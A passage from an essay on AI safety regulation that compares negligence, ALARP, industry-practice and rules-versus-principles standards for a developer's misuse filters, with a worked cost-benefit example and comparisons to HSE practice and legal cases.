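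The cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected harm it would prevent, rather than the total expected harm. Suppose a developer could monitor accounts for signs of hacking for $2 million a year. Without monitoring, there is a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that causes $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm (P × L) is $5 million a year. If monitoring would prevent the attack entirely, leaving it out is negligent. If it would remove only a fifth of the chance, it is worth $1 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer may leave it out.

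Judges rarely do this calculation because they seldom have reliable figures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino say the practical aim is to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction. That makes negligence a flexible standard, but a developer may not learn what it required until a court rules on an accident.

Liability also gives too little protection against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but shareholders would lose money on it. A regulator can apply the standard of reasonable care before release, without waiting for a lawsuit over damages the company couldn't pay.

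### Following the industry

Comparing a developer with its competitors doesn't require estimating the chance of disaster. HSE makes most of its judgments this way. It expects companies to follow relevant good practice, and they cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify departing from that practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective.

But good practice and common practice can differ. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not reduce risk enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

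The phrase "state of the art" can hide this difference. In Kalkar, the German judges distinguished three standards: the rules that practitioners generally accept, the more advanced state of technology, and the state of science and technology. Under the last standard, the authorities must refuse the licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a milder definition from the Commission's draft request for AI standards, which referred to a "developed stage of technical capability" that did not necessarily include the latest experimental research.

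Industry practice can also get worse. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that its reason for the change was commercial. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce any change it made.

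A company has some reason to relax its filter when a rival has none. If attackers can get the same help from the rival's model, the company's filter prevents less harm while still blocking students. But each company that relaxes its filter gives the next one the same argument. A regulator should deal with the rival's missing filter instead of accepting it as the new standard, and should let a company lower its safeguards only if the company has evidence about the risk, not just about the competition.

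### One filter under three tests

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that would kill more than 50 people. The total harm, including the deaths, would come to $10 billion. A filter would remove 60% of that chance, so it would be worth $6 million a year. The table shows four invented designs, each assessed as if it were the only one available.

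| Design | Developer's yearly cost | Users' yearly loss | Plain cost-benefit | Hand formula | ALARP, factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | $4 million | $1 million | Required | Required | Required |
| Broad filter | $4 million | $30 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| Narrow filter, with staff checking flagged requests | $20 million | $1 million | Not required | Not required | Required |
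| Staff checking every request | $80 million | $1 million | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The broad filter fails only under plain cost-benefit analysis, which counts users' losses as well as the developer's. The Hand formula in its basic form counts only the developer's burden. A judge could correct this by considering how much less useful the filter makes the model, but an inspector following HSE's cost rules could not.

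Only ALARP requires staff to check flagged requests, because under it the developer must spend up to ten times the $6 million benefit, or $60 million. HSE does not set this factor. If it were three, the maximum would fall to $18 million and ALARP would give the same result as the other two tests.

The cost of checking every request exceeds the ALARP maximum by only a third. HSE notes that some inputs to these calculations could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so it would not accept such a small excess as a reason not to check every request unless the developer had already used cautious figures.

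Even with the filter, the chance of the attack would be 1 in 2,500 a year, twice HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. A regulator who applied that limit would demand more protection or refuse the release, whatever the three cost tests required.

### Specific rules or general principles

A law can state its standard as a broad principle or as a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the principle that frontier AI should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules are easier and less expensive to enforce than principles, and they give developers more certainty about what is required, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking.

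Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. They assume, among other things, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them but have the wrong incentives, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules may be better if those assumptions are wrong.

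The history of filters supports starting with principles. A rule requiring Anthropic's first-generation system would soon have tied developers to an outdated filter. The judges in Kalkar similarly defended the law's open wording, arguing that rigid rules could hold back both technology and protection.

Close supervision is the weaker part of the plan. The AI Office has struggled to get access to several models, and if nobody supervises how a company applies a principle, the company decides what it means. Even experienced regulators need help with open standards. The nuclear industry has worked with ALARP for decades, yet the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) set out new principles for applying it in that industry.

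Fixed rules suit some duties, such as meeting deadlines for reporting incidents or making sure filters catch simple tricks like rephrased questions. But a rule can't settle in advance whether a developer should use a stricter filter or vet users, because that choice depends too much on the model and its customers.

### An upper limit with proportionality below it

HSE combines three approaches because each has a flaw when used alone. Giving everyone a right to a certain level of protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring up-to-date technology could mean that a furniture workshop has to be as clean as a medicine factory. HSE uses an upper limit for the gravest risks, weighs costs and benefits below it, and expects good practice throughout.

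An AI law could also set a fixed limit on risk. A developer could not defend a release above the limit by pointing to the millions of programmers it would help. Below the limit, the regulator would apply the proportionality test, counting the burden on students and researchers whom a filter blocks. The limit would address the strongest objection to balancing everything, which is that the people at risk could have their safety traded for other people's convenience.

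The limit need not be a probability. British law banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could be confident that any control would contain it. Lawmakers could similarly forbid the release of an AI model that gives substantial help with killing large numbers of people, unless independent testers have failed to get past its safeguards after a stated amount of effort. A regulator could check both conditions without estimating the yearly chance of an epidemic.

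Such a limit would still need judgment, since "substantial help" is vague and a test can miss an attack. Developers might also aim to finish just below the limit, so the duty to keep reducing risk beyond that point is important. Britain has both a fixed limit on asbestos exposure and a duty to reduce exposure further under ALARP. HSE (2025) concluded that lowering the limit alone was unlikely to improve health much, and that training, discipline on site and enforcement mattered more. Industry experts told HSE that most asbestos work already keeps exposure well below the limit. HSE was assessing its own system, and many of those experts work in the industry, but the conclusion is plausible where inspectors have enforced both duties for years. AI regulators have no such record yet, so they would depend more on the limit at first.

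HSE's upper limit also allows exceptions for "exceptional reasons". An AI law might need them too, for instance to let a few vetted laboratories use a dangerous model to develop a vaccine during an epidemic. Lawmakers should let someone other than the developer grant exceptions, and require that person to publish the reasons.
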